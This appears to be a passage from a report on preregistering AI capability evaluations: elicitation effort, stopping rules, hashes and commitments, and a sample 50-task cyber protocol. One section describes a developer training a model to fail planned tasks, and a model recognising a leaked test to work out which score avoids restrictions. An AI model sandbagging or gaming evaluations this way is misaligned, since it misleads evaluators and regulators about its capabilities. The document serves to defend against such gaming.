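Logging decisions constrains evaluators less than setting rules in advance, because a log records bad decisions without preventing them. This does little harm when evaluators are choosing prompts, because testing on fresh tasks corrects for a lucky choice. Repairs to the test runs need firmer limits because they change the final score directly. Evaluators also have to fix a minimum search effort in advance, because keeping a complete log doesn't stop them from ending the search too early.

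### Current guidance

In its July 2026 best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Under its fairly demanding definition, evaluators should document, review and approve both their experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report first is useful because the team has to decide how it would interpret a score of, say, 38% before it sees the actual results.

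This definition is in the document's glossary, and the main guidance is about keeping records. For each change during elicitation, evaluators should note what they changed, why, and how the results changed. They should also record the settings they discarded and label each log as a debugging run, development run or final test. The two demands are compatible if the approved plan covers the general approach and the records cover the individual changes.

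The Network also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the configuration, and 20–30% for the final measurement. If the invented cyber evaluation had 50 tasks in total, these proportions would leave only about 12 for the final measurement, giving a standard error of about 14 percentage points at a true score of 40%. To keep 50 tasks for the final measurement, the evaluators would need between 167 and 250 altogether. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

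The document covers only the part of the problem that involves automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves agents, red-teaming and human uplift studies to other guidance, although it says many of its practices are likely to apply to agents too.

Much of it builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known as AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft came out on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. It covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, the running of the evaluation, and the analysis and reporting of results. Its practices are voluntary, and the Network's document was still citing the initial draft in July. Uplift studies are getting separate treatment. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited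 comments on another draft until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

Vaccaro's template is more detailed. Researchers give the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the limits on tokens and retries, and the rules for handling refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because if they picked one prompt from fifteen, the selection itself may explain the result.

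To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher who reported only a few versions could have defended any of these conclusions.

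Vaccaro also answers an objection from Horton and colleagues, who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that low cost makes it easier to keep trying until something works, so researchers need the restraint of preregistration more. In elicitation, however, low cost is mostly an advantage, because evaluators are supposed to keep trying. They need restraint only when they measure the final score or decide to stop.

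Few published results include enough detail to check these choices. *Evaluation Cards* examined more than 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

### Registering a test before the model exists

A researcher can get around ordinary preregistration by trying every prompt on an available model, then registering the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy for studies that use language models to label data. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first eligible model that a company releases afterwards.

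They tested this on two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, although the second day was lower only about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations and counted one as a successful "hack" if its result was at least 3 percentage points above the true figure.

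The researchers gave both tasks to 20 models in order of release. A hack that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and in 32 of 44 cases for the diaries (72.7%). Six of the models were released after the researchers registered their own study on 25 March 2026. On the first of these, Grok 4.20, six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed.

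About 24% of all valid results on the diary task crossed the 3-point line. A configuration that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next in 27% of cases, so past success barely predicted future success. Most of the hacks were probably luck or quirks of a single model, and testing on the next model removed them much as a fresh test set removes selection error. When the researchers built a real difference into the diaries, testing on the next model detected it about as often as retesting on the same model did.

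Thomas and colleagues were trying to prevent inflated positive findings, and their method works because prompts transfer poorly between models. In elicitation, poor transfer can cause evaluators who keep to a registered prompt to miss a capability. Suppose one model scores 55% with the registered prompt and its successor scores only 30%. The lower score may mean that the prompt does not suit the new model, which might reach 60% with a different prompt.

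Evaluators also can't wait for another model, even though the median wait in this study would have been only about ten days, because they have to assess the model that the developer wants to release. They could still run a registered configuration first, to get a score without any tuning to the new model, and then adapt from there.

### What simulation can estimate

Sponsors use simulation when the error rate of an adaptive design is too complicated to calculate directly. They simulate the trial many times with a drug that has no effect and count how often the design declares success. ICH suggests that 100,000 or more repetitions may be necessary for each scenario. With 100,000 repetitions, the standard error for a true rate of 5% is about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000.

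Evaluators can work out the effects of sampling noise in the same way, and in simple cases they can calculate them exactly. If the developer has to show that a model is below the 40% threshold, the normal approximation lets the model solve up to 14 of the 50 tasks. But a model with a true score of 40% has an exact chance of 5.4% of solving 14 or fewer, slightly more than the permitted 5%. Its chance of solving 13 or fewer is 2.8%, so a strict protocol should set the limit at 13.

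The same methods can show how much harm a loose rule for repairs might do. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, and the evaluators wrongly classify a fifth of its failures as spurious and rerun them once. The chance of solving a task rises to

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 34.2%.

The chance that the model reaches 20 tasks by luck then rises from about 8.5% to about 23%. A team that calculates this beforehand has good reason to ask an outsider to confirm each fault.

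No simulation can supply the probability that the search will succeed. Suppose the relevant users could reach a configuration that solves 55% of tasks, and the evaluators find it with probability F. If they do, a limit of 13 tasks will almost never clear the model. If they don't, and their best configuration solves only 20%, they will clear it 89% of the time. The chance of wrongly clearing the model is therefore about

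(1 − F) × 0.89.

That is 9% if F is 90%, and about 45% if F is 50%. The 89% follows from the number of tasks, but evaluators have to guess F. A more elaborate simulation would still depend on that guess.

Sponsors have a milder version of this problem. ICH acknowledges that nobody can simulate every possible value of quantities such as the variation between patients, but a sponsor can use earlier trials to justify a plausible range and test values throughout it. Prompts and tools that nobody has thought of have no comparable range.

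Evaluators could test a stopping rule by replaying the log of an older search. Suppose a team once tried 60 changes, and only one brought a large gain. If the changes had come in random order, a rule to stop after five without a gain would have missed the good one 92% of the time. The replay can expose a careless rule, but real teams try promising ideas first, and the log contains only ideas that somebody had. Positive controls give more direct evidence about F, but only for abilities that another team has already found.

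### Keeping the plan from the developer and the model

Researchers routinely register their plans for clinical trials in public. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. Patients can read the entry for their own trial, but this rarely helps them change its result.

Publishing an elicitation protocol is riskier than publishing a clinical trial protocol. A developer that knew the planned tasks and techniques could train the model to fail those tasks or resist those techniques. The protocol might also end up in the training data of a later model, which could then recognise the test and work out which score would trigger restrictions. Exposure can spoil a test even when no one is trying to get a low score. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI notes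 that models overfit to widely distributed tests.

If a plan is kept completely secret, outsiders can't tell whether evaluators followed it or whether somebody changed it after the results came in. Wang (2026), for example, reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the US government finished a framework for evaluating advanced models without releasing the document or its metrics.

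A reasonable compromise is to publish the question, the decision rule and the reporting date, and to keep the tasks, prompts and positive controls private. The evaluators then need to prove that they did not alter the private part. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Method | Who can read the plan during testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | The registry and the evaluators | Publication may spoil the tasks for later use |
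| Deposit with a third party | The third party and the evaluators | Everyone has to trust the third party |
| Cryptographic hash | Only the evaluators | The evaluators may never reveal the plan |

To delay disclosure, evaluators register the plan under an embargo. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered its data, candidate settings and selection criteria before a pilot study, and its final settings after the pilot but before the researchers had seen any of the responses that would test their claims. Both registrations stayed private until the researchers posted the paper. This arrangement would suit elicitation well. The first registration could fix the threshold and minimum effort, and the second could fix the chosen configuration just before the test set opens, when the team knows what it is.

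MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on datasets it keeps from their developers. A third party that holds the test set in this way could also hold the protocol and control when the evaluators get access to the test set.

But depositing a plan does not ensure that researchers follow it. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) deposited its protocol and code in a public archive before an experiment with sixty simulated societies. The researchers had planned to look at no results until all sixty were complete, but their software evaluated each one as it finished. As a result, they had already seen outcomes when they corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448. They disclosed this and reported making no change to the scientific protocol in response to the results, but they had lost the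 protection that waiting was meant to provide.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Evaluators can publish the hash before testing and the file afterwards, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that they match. Zhang (2026) used such a system to lock the predictions, prompts and pass criteria for a study of physical reasoning, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. An automatic check rejects any silent edit. If Zhang finds a mistake in the plan, he creates a new version, labels the change, and leaves the old version in place.

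An ordinary hash can reveal a short secret. If the file contained only a threshold in whole percentage points, a developer could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. A *cryptographic commitment* prevents this by adding a long random string to the message. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes such a commitment as *hiding*, because it reveals nothing about the message, and *binding*, because nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages.

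Even with binding commitments, evaluators could commit to ten protocols with ten different thresholds and later reveal only the most convenient one. They could also backdate a commitment if it existed only on their own computers. An independent registry that dates and numbers every commitment solves both problems. Evaluators also have to tie each run to its plan. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the log of one test run contains the identifier of the exact rules in force, which the researchers had committed 18 seconds before the run began.

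Commitments can protect the answers too. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes storing expected outputs in a form that the test software can verify but the developer can't read. This feature is still planned, and the current version produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit.

It is probably best to combine these approaches: the evaluators would publish a commitment to the whole protocol and deposit the readable version with an institution that also holds the test tasks. The institution could later confirm that the evaluators followed the protocol, so the tasks would never have to become public.

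### Tests that disappear

Registration also makes it harder to hide a test. A model with a true score of 45%, as in the earlier example, has about a 20% chance of solving fewer than 20 of the 50 tasks by luck. If its developer can run five tests on fresh tasks and publish only the lowest score, the chance that the published score is below 20 rises to 67%. If each test had a numbered entry, readers would see five tests but only one result, and could ask for the other four.

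If an evaluation report leaves something out, readers can rarely find out from another source. *Evaluation Cards* found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

The entry must exist before the test starts, and stopping early must not erase it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) makes this a statistical rule in its protocol for auditing AI research agents. Each audit, finished or not, uses up part of an error budget that the auditors divide in advance. A developer that wanted the option of five tests might divide a 5% budget into five parts of 1%. It could then clear the model in any one test only if the model solved no more than 11 of the 50 tasks, compared with 13 for a single test. The developer would not get the 1% back by abandoning a test that was going badly.

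Developers could still rehearse in private by trying several weak configurations on their own tasks and then registering the one with the lowest score. A registry can't detect this, but a requirement for minimum effort makes such rehearsal less useful. An institution that holds the official tasks can also count how often anyone has used them.

### A sample protocol for 50 cyber tasks

The protocol below applies these ideas to the invented evaluation. The effort figures are illustrative, and a real team would base them on experience with earlier models. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) sealed the sentence that would report each possible outcome before the research began, and the draft conclusions follow that example.

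| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the chosen actor use this model to solve at least 40% of cyber tasks of this kind, with one attempt at each? |
| Actor | A skilled person with eight weeks, the ability to fine-tune the model, and up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Tasks | 200 tasks divided at random: 5 for exploration, 95 for development, 50 for the test and 50 in reserve. An outside institution holds the last 100. |
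| Positive control | The team first has to recover a known ability from a disguised older model. |
| Minimum effort | 400 hours of work, including fine-tuning on the development tasks. The search continues until 30 changes in a row have failed to raise the development score by 5 points. |
| Common failures | If more than 5% of runs reach the token limit, double it, up to the actor's maximum. If the model refuses, fine-tune it to comply. |
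| Stopping | A group separate from the elicitors decides when the search may end. |
| Second registration | The team seals its log and the configurations it will test before the test set opens. |
| Scoring | A program checks each answer. A reviewer who does not know the running total must confirm a fault before the team repairs it and reruns the task once. |
| Decision | If every tested configuration solves 13 tasks or fewer: "The model is below the threshold under the configurations tested." If any solves 20 or more: "The model appears to have reached the threshold." Otherwise: "The evaluation has not shown that the model is below the threshold." The developer adds safeguards in the last two cases. |
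| Further test | The team may use the reserve tasks once, for configurations that did not pass or that it built later. The limit is then 12 tasks. |
| Reporting | The developer publishes the outcome within 30 days of the planned test date, even if the team abandons the test. |

With limits of 13 and 12 tasks, the chance of wrongly clearing a configuration whose true score is 40% is at most 2.8% + 1.3% = 4.1%.

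Under the deviation rule, the team may always add effort but must justify reducing it. If someone thinks of a new tool in the seventh week, the team logs the idea and tries it. To skip fine-tuning, the team must give its reason in writing before the test set opens, and the stopping group must agree. The published result then mentions the omission.

Rerunning a valid failure or adding test tasks beyond the reserve does not count as added effort, because either could change the result by chance.

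*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* uses a stricter rule, under which any silent departure from the plan voids the result. Here, a silent departure should void only the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. If it also voided positive findings, a developer could get rid of an unwelcome result by breaking its own protocol.
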